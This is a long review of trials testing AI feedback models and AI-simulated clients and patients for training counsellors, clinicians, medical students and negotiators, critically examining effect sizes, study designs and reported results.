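Suppose a client says she cries in the car every morning before work, and the trainee tells her to look for another job. The model might mark the reply as weak on suggestions and empathy, and explain that the trainee first needs to understand what the client's mornings are like. It might then suggest a different reply: "That sounds like a painful way to start the day. What goes through your mind in the car?"

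To teach the model this format, the researchers took 400 conversations from a public collection in which briefly trained crowd workers supported one another. GPT-4 drafted comments on each conversation, and two mental health practitioners hired through the freelancing site Upwork corrected the drafts. Stanford HAI credits the annotations to supervisors at Stanford's medical school, but the supervisors mainly contributed to the format. Some of what CARE teaches therefore came from GPT-4's drafts. This is less worrying because the practitioners preferred comments written with those drafts to comments written without them 61% of the time, and had no strong preference in another 20% of cases.

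Bad advice does more harm than dull advice when training counsellors, so Chaszczewicz and colleagues concentrated on the model's worst feedback. They had the model write several versions of its feedback on the same reply. The software replaced the trainee's reply with each suggested alternative, and the model estimated how likely that alternative was to be appropriate. They then trained the model towards the highest-scoring versions and away from the lowest-scoring ones.

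This could have reinforced the model's own mistakes, so the researchers checked its scores against human judgement. Experts preferred the higher-scoring version in 63% of cases and the lower-scoring one in only 8%. They also rated the worst 1% of the improved model's feedback at 3.16 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the earlier model. A score of 3 meant "acceptable", so even the improved model's worst feedback was usually passable.

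On 20 test conversations, experts still rated the model's suggested alternatives lower than those practitioners had corrected, with an average of 4.03 out of 5 against 4.38. Chaszczewicz and colleagues warn that the model is no substitute for expert feedback and say trainees should use their own judgement to discard bad advice, but beginners are the least able to do that.

### What happened to the 94 novices

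Each novice took part in one session of about 75 minutes. They talked to a simulated client before and after a practice period so that the researchers could compare the two performances. During practice, both groups worked with simulated clients, and one group also received the feedback model's comments.

The researchers then scored the novices' replies using classifiers, which are models trained to decide whether a reply shows a particular skill. The classifiers detected strong uses of empathy, reflections and questions, as well as suggestions that needed improvement.

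The novices who practised with feedback improved their reflections and questions, with small to medium effect sizes (d = 0.32 to 0.39). Those who practised without it did not improve in either skill, and their empathy fell (d = 0.52). The difference in empathy between the two groups was d = 0.72. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average novice with feedback ahead of about 76% of those without it.

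Stanford HAI reports that the feedback group "showed increased empathy", which overstates the result. The group's clear gains were in reflections and questions, and much of the difference in empathy came from a decline among those who practised without feedback.

The novices also differed in what they said they had learned. Those who received feedback wrote about listening to clients and validating their feelings. Those who practised without feedback were still trying to solve the client's problem, though practising with the simulated client had usefully taught them to gather more information before offering a solution.

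### Why practice alone may have reduced empathy

The researchers think novices made fewer suggestions because the clients responded to suggestions with doubt. They also think novices had little reason to keep expressing empathy, because the clients answered much as they would have without it.

Suppose a simulated client writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her. The trainee says that must be lonely and asks when it started. The client replies that it was in June, after an argument about money. Later the trainee is in more of a hurry and only asks what the argument was about, and the client explains just as fully. The trainee then suggests a letter of apology, and the client says her sister would probably throw it away. The trainee can tell from these replies that the suggestion came too soon, but not that the first message, which was kinder and took longer to write, was better than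 the second.

Although the client carried on talking, a feedback model can supply the missing lesson by flagging that the second message ignored the client's feelings.

Louie and colleagues published the instructions for two clients that the team later used in a psychotherapy class, and these make this explanation more plausible. One client is the patient mentioned earlier who doubts suggestions, a 35-year-old man who feels abandoned after the holidays. None of his eight rules is about reacting to empathy. The other is Katrina, a 24-year-old woman with depression and suicidal thoughts, who under her rules should gradually open up if the therapist shows empathy and patience. A trainee who is cold to Katrina should therefore learn less about her, as might happen with a real client.

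The researchers could test their explanation by giving half of a new group clients like Katrina and the other half clients with no such rule, with no feedback for anyone. If they are right, empathy should decline less among the counsellors given clients like Katrina. Until someone runs this test, the explanation is a reasonable guess made after seeing the result.

### Other evidence that feedback helps

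An experiment with a much cruder simulated client also found that feedback helped. In *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to recruit 151 people without counselling training. Everyone read a short introduction to open questions and reflections and then chatted with ClientBot. Half also received immediate feedback on whether they were using these skills.

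During practice, reflections made up 21.4% of messages from people who got feedback and 11.2% of messages from those who didn't. In a final five-minute test without feedback, the figures were 14.1% and 8%. People who had received feedback also asked more open questions during practice, but not in the test, so they may have been following the prompts without forming a habit.

The researchers trained ClientBot on film dialogue and 2,354 psychotherapy transcripts. It generated "I don't know" so often that they made the phrase rarer, and they banned "I love you". A client this limited could hardly have taught anyone much through its own reactions, but feedback still made a difference. For learning a single skill such as reflection, good feedback may matter more than a lifelike client.

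*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on a harder task. The researchers asked 43 novice counsellors to answer ten messages from clients who were showing resistance, meaning reluctance to disclose, agree or change. They then gave 22 novices scores and explanations from an AI model, and gave the other 21 no feedback. The novices who received feedback improved more, but the researchers graded the answers with their own model. ReflexAI's study has the same weakness.

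### Weaknesses in the CARE trial

Everyone in the trial practised with AI, so the results can't show whether CARE works better than an hour with a textbook or a classmate. The trial of SOPHIE, a simulated cancer patient for clinicians, did include people who trained without the software. The lack of such a group in the CARE trial also makes the fall in empathy harder to interpret. Participants may have been tired after an hour of typing to simulated strangers. But tiredness should have affected both groups, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

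A classifier's score can also depend heavily on the measure used. Researchers often use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's selections that are correct with the share of the correct replies that it finds. Suppose experts find 25 strong reflections among 220 replies, and the classifier also picks out 25, but only 14 are the same. It has missed 11 and wrongly included 11, so its F1 score is 0.56. It has still labelled 90% of the replies correctly, because most contain no strong reflection and are easy to reject.

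Those are close to the real figures for reflections, according to Louie and colleagues, who used the same classifiers in their later study. The F1 was 0.74 for empathy and about 0.77 for questions. The researchers had used the conversations behind these scores to choose the classifiers' settings, so the classifiers would probably do somewhat worse on new conversations. Human experts also disagree with each other, and pairs of them gave the same label for strong empathy to 79% of replies.

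Random mistakes of this kind would usually make a difference between groups look smaller, but a shared bias could make it look larger. The coaching and the grading are related here too, because the researchers trained the classifiers mainly on the same 400 annotated conversations they used to train the feedback model.

This bias might explain some of the feedback group's gains, but it can't easily explain the other group's decline in empathy, since those novices never saw the feedback. The decline is therefore one of the trial's more credible findings, though it still depends on an imperfect empathy classifier.

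Three experts labelled 370 replies from ten of the novices, five in each group, but they did this to check the classifiers. A better test would have had people score every novice's first and last conversation without knowing the novice's group. With 94 novices, that is 188 short chats, which a few paid experts could manage.

The trial left out suicidal clients, measured success only with simulated clients, and had no follow-up. It is therefore unknown whether the gains lasted even a day or transferred to real clients.

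CARE hasn't been shown to help clients, but the evidence that human supervision helps them is also thin. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which supervision had a small effect on patients' symptoms that was not statistically significant.

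### Confidence without skill

Ryan Louie, who led the trial, told Stanford HAI that practice alone made novices more confident. Trainers who relied on questionnaires would therefore have judged practice without feedback a success, and the novices had no obvious reason to suspect that their empathy had declined.

Some extra confidence is useful even when skill hasn't changed, because a volunteer who is too nervous to take a first shift can't help anyone. But a helper who is both more confident and less empathic may be less likely to ask for advice, which is a problem if they are about to meet real clients.

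Da Silva and colleagues reviewed 73 sources, including a study in which people practised with a chatbot and then either received AI feedback or reviewed their own work. Confidence in counselling rose and anxiety fell, but the differences between the groups were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If confidence rises about as much with or without feedback, a teacher can't use it to decide which tool to buy.

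### Comparing one reply at a time

If practice needs feedback to be useful, trainees have to think about the feedback. But they can skip the comments, or copy the suggested wording without understanding why it is better. Louie and colleagues studied this in the second half of a ten-week psychotherapy course, with 25 doctoral students who practised by speaking to simulated patients.

The researchers ran a micro-randomised trial because an ordinary trial would have split the students into four groups of about six, too small to compare. Each time a student finished a practice session, the software chose one of four review activities at random, so the same student might get AI feedback after one session and none after the next. Over five weeks, the students completed 171 practice sessions, and the software made a median of seven random choices for each student.

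The design is good for measuring immediate effects, such as how useful a student finds a review, but poor for measuring slow ones. Each student could receive a mixture of all four activities, so the results can't show which activity would have produced the best therapist by the end of the course.

The activities differed in whether students received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on single replies. In the whole-session activities, students considered what had been challenging and what they would change. In the single-reply activity with feedback, they used the side-by-side comparison and second attempt described earlier. In the one without feedback, they looked at one of their own replies and considered what they had intended, how it had affected the patient and whether they would change it.

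After the review, students rated the session's value from 1 to 7. The intervals in the table show the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Review activity | Estimated rating | Difference from first row | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, whole session | 4.61 | – | – |
| No feedback, single replies | 4.06 | −0.55 | −2.18 to +1.08 |
| AI feedback, whole session | 4.66 | +0.05 | −0.91 to +1.02 |
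| AI feedback, single replies | 5.90 | +1.29 | +0.29 to +2.29 |

Combining feedback with looking at single replies improved the rating, but either one alone added almost nothing. Louie and colleagues argue that seeing two replies to the same patient gives the student something definite to compare. General questions about a whole session can be answered without engaging with any particular suggestion, and a student who sees only their own reply may not notice what is wrong with it.

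Students' comments support the second point. Ten of the 15 who remembered reviewing single replies without feedback wished they knew why the software had chosen those replies. It had picked them using the feedback model's scores but did not display this.

The rewritten replies also suggest that the comparison made students think. Without feedback, they changed five of ten replies. With feedback, they changed 15 of 17, combining their own words with the model's in ten and copying the model's version exactly in five. This is encouraging for anyone worried that a whole class will end up talking like one AI system, though the sample is only 27 replies.

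Students usually skipped the written reflection, which weakens this explanation. They completed it after 16 of the 88 sessions with questions about single replies, and after one of the 48 with questions about the whole session. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the two replies side by side. A trial that showed students both replies, with and without the reflection questions, could settle this.

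Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and those who did may have been the ones who found the review useful. The two rating questions asked about the value of the practice session, so a moving conversation with the patient could also have raised the score. A software fault affected 48% of the occasions when students should have reflected on a whole session, and the main analysis left these occasions out. When the researchers included them, the advantage of the best combination shrank from 1.29 to 1.00 but remained statistically significant.

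Louie and colleagues write in their abstract that this combination significantly outperformed all the other conditions. The tests they report compare each activity only with the first row of the table. The ratings make it likely that feedback with single replies also beat feedback with whole sessions, but they report no direct test of that difference.

The top-rated activity did not lead to better scores. In the next practice session, students asked fewer strong questions, according to the classifiers. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students were resisting the AI's advice and trying other approaches. That is possible, since the course had moved on from basic listening to subjects such as a patient's attraction to the therapist, where asking more questions isn't always the best response. The drop could also be due to chance, because it was only just significant and was one of 12 such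 comparisons.

The classroom trial doesn't show whether feedback protects empathy either, because its reported estimates for empathy are identical to those for reflections to three decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

### What the students wanted instead

In the end-of-course survey, 17 of 25 students who had used CARE in class complained that its feedback was unhelpful. The model commented on the same few microskills every week, even when students were trying something more advanced. It also read only the transcript, so it could praise a kind sentence that the student had said in a flat voice.

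Seventeen students also wished the simulated patient could tell them how they had made it feel. This would address the problem the earlier trial exposed, because a trainee who hears that a remark felt dismissive gets a reason to show empathy. But the model has no feelings to report, so its answers would need checking against what real clients say about similar remarks.

*Deliberate Practice Bundles in the Classroom* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) followed the whole two-course sequence. In the first course, students role-played with one another and could add AI feedback to their classmates' comments. Only nine of the 29 students chose to, and many of the others hesitated because of privacy concerns. Those nine found their classmates' feedback more helpful and nuanced than the AI's. In the second course, students preferred practising with videos of patients to practising with the AI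 because the videos were more realistic and emotionally expressive, although many valued being able to have a conversation with the AI. Halfway through the course, the instructor began giving feedback as well because students felt that the AI was neglecting their relationship with the patient.

These students could compare CARE with classmates, an instructor and good videos, but many volunteers have much less to compare it with. Louie told Stanford HAI that the team is adapting CARE for community mental health centres that train their own counsellors, and is starting a collaboration in India that will require a different language and cultural setting. Mediocre feedback could be more useful where the alternative is none, but fewer people would be there to notice when it is wrong.

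## Clinicians and medical students: AI patients against reading, actors and ordinary teaching

The CARE trial measured counsellors' skills only with simulated clients. In several medical trials, people practised with an AI patient and were then tested with human actors or in ordinary examinations. These trials also included people who trained without the software, so they can begin to show whether an AI patient is worth using.

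So far, AI patients have done better than reading and roughly as well as actors, but it is unclear whether they add much to a good communication course. Reading about a difficult conversation is easy to beat because it involves no practice, while actors are harder to beat. When students already take a full communication course, an AI patient can only add to what they have learned there.

### Against reading: SOPHIE

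SOPHIE, a system from the University of Rochester, lets clinicians practise telling patients that their illness can't be cured. The simulated patient is a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer, who appears as an animated figure on a video call and answers aloud.

In earlier versions, fixed rules wrote her replies, which sounded scripted, or an LLM wrote them freely and drifted off the subject. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, describe a version that combines the two:

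1. The software transcribes what the clinician says and compares it with a set of expected conversational moves, which the designers based partly on real cancer consultations.
2. If it finds a match, the rules produce an outline of the patient's reply and choose an emotion to go with it.
3. An LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turns the outline into natural speech.
4. If nothing matches, the LLM writes the reply without an outline.
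5. The animated figure speaks the reply with a suitable facial expression.

This resembles the newer version of Lilobot, the simulated bullied child, in which rules also keep the conversation on course.

The training has three modules. "Empathize" covers responding to distress, "Be Explicit" covers explaining the likely course of the illness clearly, and "Empower" covers finding out what matters to the patient and planning with them. After each module, the software points out what the clinician did well and what they missed, and suggests other wording. For "Be Explicit", it also measures speaking speed, reading level and the number of hedging words, so a clinician who says "there may possibly be some progression" can see why the patient might not have understood. For "Empower", it counts questions and shows how evenly the clinician and the patient shared the conversation.

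The trial had 51 participants, including medical and nursing students and practising clinicians. Everyone watched a video about the three skills and then talked to an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. Half spent the next 30 minutes with SOPHIE, while the other half read about the same skills. Everyone then had a second conversation with an actor.

The actor in each conversation scored the participant without knowing which training they had received. Four more actors scored the recordings, and they didn't know which conversation had come first either. The researchers averaged the five ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

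| Skill | Reading group, before and after | SOPHIE group, before and after | Extra gain with SOPHIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Be Explicit | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Empathize | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Overall | 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.09 |

The extra overall gain was 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14), or nine marks out of 100. This is stronger evidence than the CARE trial's because the scores came from blinded human raters instead of a classifier.

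But the two groups finished almost level, at 0.67 and 0.65, and their final empathy scores were the same. The SOPHIE group gained more largely because it started lower, which must have been chance, since the researchers assigned people at random. People who do unusually badly in one conversation tend to do better in the next even without training, which may explain some of the extra gain.

The usual remedy is to compare the final scores after adjusting for the first ones. Judging from the group averages, SOPHIE's advantage would then be between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how well first scores predict final ones. SOPHIE probably helped, but 0.09 is a high estimate of its effect.

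The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the simulated patient, because the SOPHIE group had both practice and personal feedback and the reading group had neither. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 but the patient's realism only 3.4. Some found her "creepy", and they noticed stock phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions". SOPHIE has only six emotional expressions besides a neutral one, whereas *EmoPatient* (2026) describes a palliative care simulator designed around changes in the patient's emotions.

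The whole trial took place in one sitting. Participants met the second actor straight after half an hour on three named skills, and the raters scored them on those skills. Two of the actors' three cases were lung cancer, like SOPHIE's own. It would be more surprising and more useful if a nurse still asked better questions a month later, at the end of a long shift. Nobody has tested this, and a later comparison would have been difficult because the researchers offered SOPHIE to the reading group after the study.

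*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of SOPHIE that the Rochester group made easier to use on a large scale. It runs in a web browser, offers 24 scenarios and uses an LLM to score the conversations. The LLM agreed with human raters about as well as individual human raters did. Users scored higher in their second conversation than in their first, but there was no comparison group, so they may have just been getting used to the software.

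### Against actors

The largest comparison with actors took place at the universities of Nottingham and Lincoln in England. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) used a crossover design, in which every student has both kinds of training in random order. Of the 396 third-year medical students on the course, 378 completed at least one of the study's surveys.

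For the AI training, students worked alone with SimConverse, a commercial program they spoke to by microphone. They had to interview three simulated patients at least twice each, and received marks and comments after every attempt. For the actor training, five or six students shared an actor and a clinical tutor for three hours. Each student interviewed the actor once, for 10 to 15 minutes, then watched the others and discussed the interviews. Students therefore got much more practice in the AI training, but in the actor training they had an experienced teacher and could learn from one another.

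Before and after each session, students rated their own communication skills on 11 ten-point scales. Their average rose by 1.14 points with the AI, from 6.70 to 7.84, and by 1.50 points with actors, from 6.35 to 7.86. The gain with the AI was 0.36 points smaller (95% interval 0.13 to 0.60).

Tyrrell and colleagues give a P value of .04 for this difference, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But their interval implies a P value of about .003, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Actors did better on either figure, but the paper may understate the result by describing it as only just significant.

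A bigger problem is that the study relied on self-ratings, and its own figures show how much these can shift. By the second session, 26 hours after the first, students who had started with the AI rated themselves at 6.26 and those who had started with actors at 6.62. Both figures are more than a point below the averages that students gave straight after training. The students are unlikely to have lost most of a new skill overnight. They probably rated themselves generously at the end of a lesson and more cautiously when they were about to face another patient.

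The gap was wider when students rated their satisfaction out of ten, with averages of 9.21 for actors and 8.09 for the AI. The largest difference was in how engaging they found the session, which scored 9.11 with actors and 7.45 with the AI. A smaller share also finished the AI training. About 87% completed the actor session, while 69% completed the six required conversations with the AI. Students spent an average of 1 hour 53 minutes on the AI training, which was timetabled for three hours. It is easier for a bored student to quit a session on a laptop than to leave a room with a tutor in it.

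Excluding setup costs, the AI training cost £33.48 per student and the actor training £61.75. The universities paid the tutor £200 and the actor £115 for each half-day of actor training, so most of the potential saving comes from doing without the tutor, as in the earlier costings of practice with actors. A cheaper course might keep the tutor for one session and use the software for the rest, but this study didn't test that.

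#### Examination scores

*Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 third-year students at Duy Tan University in Vietnam who practised asking about symptoms and medical background with either AI patients or trained actors. At the end of the course, examiners who didn't know how each student had trained scored them in a practical exam (OSCE). The AI group averaged 6.5 out of 10 and the actor group 6.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

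The researchers designed the trial to find out whether the AI was better. After finding no significant difference, they tested whether the two methods were equivalent, meaning less than one point apart, and concluded that they were. But when they adjusted for students' ages and classes, the AI group's lead grew to 0.48 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.2. The interval now extends past the one-point limit, but only in the AI's favour.

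Both calculations suggest that the AI group did not do much worse. The main reason for caution is that the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to each method, and there were only four. One unusually good teacher, or one class that got on badly, could shift the result by half a point, and no statistical adjustment can reliably correct for this with so few classes.

#### More practice, or better feedback?

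A Chinese trial appears to favour AI patients over actors. *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned senior medical students to two hours of practice with one or the other, and analysed results from 82 of them. A DeepSeek LLM played the AI patients, and four students with acting experience played the human ones, using the same scripts.

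The researchers scored students with SEGUE, a 25-item checklist for medical consultations. Before training, the two groups averaged 12.90 and 12.79. Afterwards, the AI group averaged 18.53 and the actor group 17.33, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.51). All the students took the test with human actors, which should, if anything, have favoured the group that trained with them.

But the AI group had also practised more, averaging 4.10 conversations to the actor group's 3.79. When the researchers adjusted for this and for the students' starting scores, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (P = .163). Elsewhere, the paper reports that the difference remained significant after the same two adjustments (P = .01), but that figure probably comes from an analysis that adjusted only for starting scores. The researchers base their discussion on the non-significant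 result.

They conclude that the AI's advantage may be largely that it lets students practise more often. That would still be a real advantage, since availability is a major reason to use an AI patient. But extra practice doesn't fully explain the result. Students in the AI group completed only about a third of a conversation more on average than those in the actor group, and finished 1.2 points ahead. For practice alone to explain that lead, one extra conversation would have to add almost four points, but students gained only about five points from all their conversations together.

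Feedback is a more likely explanation. After each conversation, the AI group received a report with scores and specific suggestions based on the checklist, while the actor group received no feedback during training. The AI group's lead was clearest on items a student needs to do only once, such as addressing the patient politely. It was smaller, and not statistically significant, on items a student has to keep up throughout the conversation, such as avoiding leading questions. A report that lists missed items should help most with the first kind, because a student can remember to include them next time.

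The trial therefore compared AI patients plus feedback with actors alone. This is a weak version of training with actors, because they normally comment on the conversation themselves or work alongside a tutor who does. This trial and the CARE trial together suggest that a school choosing between human and AI patients should first ask who will tell students what they did wrong.

The student actors' experience does support one common argument for AI patients. All four refused to play the role again, and one said that watching the nervous "doctors" made them anxious too. The study had only about one actor for every 20 students, and some conversations lasted less than five minutes. Professional actors would probably have coped better, but they would have cost more.

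### Added to ordinary teaching

Most medical schools already teach communication, so they need to know whether an AI patient would add anything. Wang and colleagues tested this with SimPatient, a chatbot from the University of St Andrews in Scotland, in the one-year trial mentioned earlier. All 50 students took the standard course, which included practice, feedback and discussion with instructors. Twenty-two of them, chosen by coin toss, could also use SimPatient for the last three months of the year. The researchers asked them to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more.

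The outcome was each student's score at the communication station of their ordinary OSCE, relative to the pass mark. Between the first-year and second-year examinations, the average rose by 10.96 points in the SimPatient group and 6.11 points in the other. The researchers' statistical model put the extra gain at 4.42 points, with a 95% interval from −13.61 to 22.44. (Subtracting one average gain from the other gives 4.85, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

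The trial was too imprecise to show whether SimPatient works. The interval runs from SimPatient lowering scores by 13 points to raising them by 22. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so these limits correspond to effect sizes of about −0.6, a medium-sized harm, and 1.0, a large benefit.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a 4.42-point gain from SimPatient. A trial with the same design would need roughly 1,700 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size, and few medical schools have that many in a year group. Several schools could run a trial together, or researchers could use a longer examination with several communication stations to measure each student more reliably.

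The paper is also inconsistent about how many students the main comparison included. According to the results section, the researchers analysed all 50, because everyone took the OSCE as part of their degree. According to the limitations section, 13 students who didn't follow the study's procedures had no final scores, and the main analysis covered only students with complete data, which would leave 37. If the researchers did leave out students who gave up on SimPatient, the remaining ones may have been the most diligent, which would make the comparison with the other group unfair.

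The version of SimPatient in the trial also probably lacked detailed automatic feedback, since Wang and colleagues write that later versions include a system that evaluates students' performance. In the CARE trial, novices who practised conversations without such feedback did not improve. Wang and colleagues suspect that SimPatient's simulated patients were too easy, because they gave students little emotion or uncertainty to deal with.

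Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual patients and standardized patients combined training*, report a more encouraging result from a hospital at Peking University. They randomly assigned 80 medical students to four weeks of training with actors alone or with actors and AI patients. The group that also used AI patients improved more. This supports using the two together, as long as that group didn't simply get more practice.

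### Large gains without a comparison group

The most impressive results come from studies that test the same students before and after training, without a comparison group. The effect size of 2.58 mentioned earlier comes from one of these studies. *DIALOGUE* (Suárez-García, Chavez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 Mexican medical students to tell people that they have type 2 diabetes.

Students first watched a 40-minute video about how to give a diagnosis. It covered empathy, clear explanation and the patient's emotions, which were much the same things the examiners scored. The students then had ten conversations with ChatGPT, which played the patient, and asked it for feedback after each one. None of them had taken a course on the subject before, so the video alone could have raised their scores considerably.

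The test also changed, from a spoken conversation with an AI patient before the training to an in-person meeting with human actors afterwards. The item that improved most was greeting the patient and checking their identity, which rose from 1.68 to 4.08 out of 5. Students may have learned to do this, but they also had little reason to check a chatbot's identity in the first test. The marking scheme also included eye contact and open posture, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge these fairly in a spoken conversation with software. The rise might have been much smaller if students had met actors both times.

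The Chinese trial by Sun and colleagues shows how much difference a comparison group makes. The scores of students who used AI patients rose from 12.90 to 18.53, an effect size of about 2.4, which is close to the Mexican result. But the students who practised with actors also improved, with an effect size of about 2.1. The effect size for the difference between the groups was only 0.51, and that includes the effect of giving feedback to only one group.

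Before-and-after studies are still a reasonable first step because they are cheap and can show whether students will finish the training and whether the software breaks down. In the Mexican study, 30 of the 32 students who started also took the final test, and no one reported distress. A school could reasonably use results like these to decide whether to run a trial, but they aren't enough for deciding whether to replace its actors.

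### What the reviews combine

Reviews of this research are often worded more confidently than the individual trials. Kilincel, Bulut and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training* that AI patients appear to be effective for teaching psychiatric interviewing. Their meta-analysis covers ten studies with about 450 participants, from nursing students to practising clinicians.

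The researchers sensibly judged the outcomes too different to combine into one overall figure and grouped the studies by outcome instead. But their summary table describes the effects only in phrases such as "moderate improvement", and some of the groupings are odd. The analysis of learners' confidence includes a confidence questionnaire, a measure of clinicians' empathy and interviews with 15 nursing students about their experiences. Such interviews can be informative, but they don't produce an average to combine with a test score.

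Several of the ten studies had no comparison group, and several tested scripted patients from before LLMs. The researchers rated only two of the ten as at low risk of bias. One of the larger studies of an LLM patient compared its students' interview scores with those of an earlier group (28.1 and 27.1). The review shows that people have tried AI patients in many parts of psychiatric training, usually with encouraging results, but it doesn't provide a trustworthy estimate of how much they help.

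*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, 12 in all, with 546 participants. In the ten that reported skill scores, trainees who had AI assistance scored 0.80 standard deviations higher than those taught traditionally, which counts as a large effect. Most of these trials, however, taught skills unrelated to conversation, such as surgery, ultrasound and guiding a camera into the lungs, often with software that recognises what is on the screen and corrects the trainee.

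The advantage of LLM-based tools was not statistically significant (P = .08). The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence on assessing patients, which includes communication and history-taking, as very low. As with the SimPatient trial, a few varied studies have not settled the question.

One trial in that review is unusually favourable to AI patients. Fifth-year medical students practised taking histories for half an hour, three times a week for four weeks, with either a GPT-based patient or an experienced instructor playing one. Both groups received feedback, so the comparison was fairer than the one in the SEGUE study. According to Wang and colleagues, who also cite the trial, it had 56 students, and the AI group scored 86.79 in a structured examination, against 73.64 for the instructor group. A 13-point advantage over practice with an experienced instructor is surprising, and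 another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

Nursing has even fewer good trials. *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 19 studies, of which three were randomised trials. In one of the three, which taught breast self-examination, students who trained with an AI character on a screen did worse than those who trained with actors. A screen is poorly suited to teaching a physical skill, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI characters teach conversation. Across the studies, students liked practising privately and repeating a case, but complained of robotic replies and missing body language.

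Medical schools already seem to be using AI patients cautiously. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a 2026 review, found that simulated patients were the most common use of AI in teaching clinical skills. Schools mainly offered them for ungraded practice, often outside timetabled classes. This fits the evidence fairly well, because a student who uses an AI patient in the evening would usually have no other practice then.

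Jiang and colleagues found no studies that tracked whether nurses kept their skills or used them in clinical work. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, also found none that followed learners from AI practice to appointments with real patients. Medical and nursing schools are well suited to run the kind of randomised test suggested for crisis lines, because their students go on to supervised placements. Patients and supervisors there could judge how well each student listened and explained, without knowing who had practised with AI.

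## Negotiators and police: practising conflict with an AI opponent

Simulated patients usually want the trainee's help, but a car seller wants the trainee's money, and a driver who refuses to get out of the car wants the officer to go away. An LLM playing either role has to keep disagreeing with the trainee, which is hard because LLMs tend to give in to whoever is talking to them.

In two randomised trials, laypeople who practised with an AI opponent and received feedback got better at bargaining or handling an argument, at least immediately afterwards. The evidence from serving police officers is much thinner. We found two evaluations, one with three officers and one with six. We found none with crisis negotiators, the specialists who talk to hostage-takers and to people who have barricaded themselves in or are threatening suicide.

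### Bargaining over a price

The largest trial tested a negotiation coach from Columbia University, which Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) describe in *ACE*. GPT-4 plays a seller and the trainee plays the buyer. To find out what learners get wrong, the researchers recorded business students haggling over used cars and consulted negotiation experts. They identified two errors in preparation (setting the wrong maximum price or the wrong target) and six in the conversation: skipping small talk, letting the seller name a price first, opening too high, conceding too much, giving no reason for an offer, and closing badly, for instance by gloating.

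After the negotiation, ACE reviews the transcript as follows:

1. An LLM extracts the price from each of the buyer's offers.
2. Formulas check whether the price was a good opening or a good concession.
3. The LLM looks for errors of language, such as an offer without a reason.
4. It explains each error, using comments by negotiation instructors as models.
5. It rewrites the buyer's message with the errors corrected.

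In the car scenario, the buyer has $13,500 to spend, and similar cars sell for $11,000 to $15,000. The buyer doesn't know that a dealer has offered the seller $12,500. Any price between $12,500 and $13,500 therefore suits both sides, so they are bargaining over $1,000.

By ACE's standards, the buyer should set a maximum of $13,500 and a target in the bottom third of the range from $11,000 to that maximum, so no more than $11,833. Each new offer should then be below the midpoint between the buyer's last offer and the lower of the seller's price and the buyer's maximum.

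In a sample conversation, the seller asks for $16,000, the buyer offers $12,500, and the seller comes down to $15,000. The buyer then offers $13,100 and apologises for not being able to go higher. ACE marks this as conceding too much because the offer is above $13,000, the midpoint between $12,500 and $13,500. It suggests offering $12,800 and mentioning a tight budget and the market price. The buyer ends up paying $13,500, which is $1,000 more than the seller needed.

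The formulas don't always fit the simulated seller. Under ACE's rule, if the seller names a price first, the buyer's opening offer should be low enough that the midpoint between the two prices is no higher than the buyer's target. With an asking price of $16,000 and a target of $11,833, the buyer should open at $7,667 or less. But the seller is instructed to dismiss any offer below $8,000 as very unrealistic, so a trainee who did the arithmetic correctly would have their offer dismissed.

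ACE is also least reliable at detecting the students' most common error, closing badly, which occurred in 36 of 40 conversations. Its F1 score for detecting that error is 0.54.

#### The experiment

Shea and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, recruited 390 people online and had usable results from 374. Everyone negotiated twice as the buyer, first for the car and then for a summer sublet. After the first negotiation, one group received ACE's feedback, another received general suggestions from GPT-4, and the third received nothing. No group received feedback after the second negotiation.

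| Feedback after the first negotiation | People | Average car price | Average sublet price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 119 | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| General suggestions | 129 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| None | 126 | $12,948 | $7,827 |

The groups performed about equally in the first negotiation. In the second, the ACE group paid $299 less on average than the group without feedback. The ACE group improved between the two negotiations (d = 0.38), while neither of the other groups improved significantly. The ACE group also bargained for longer, more than eight minutes compared with six for the group without feedback, so part of the benefit may have come from learning not to settle too soon.

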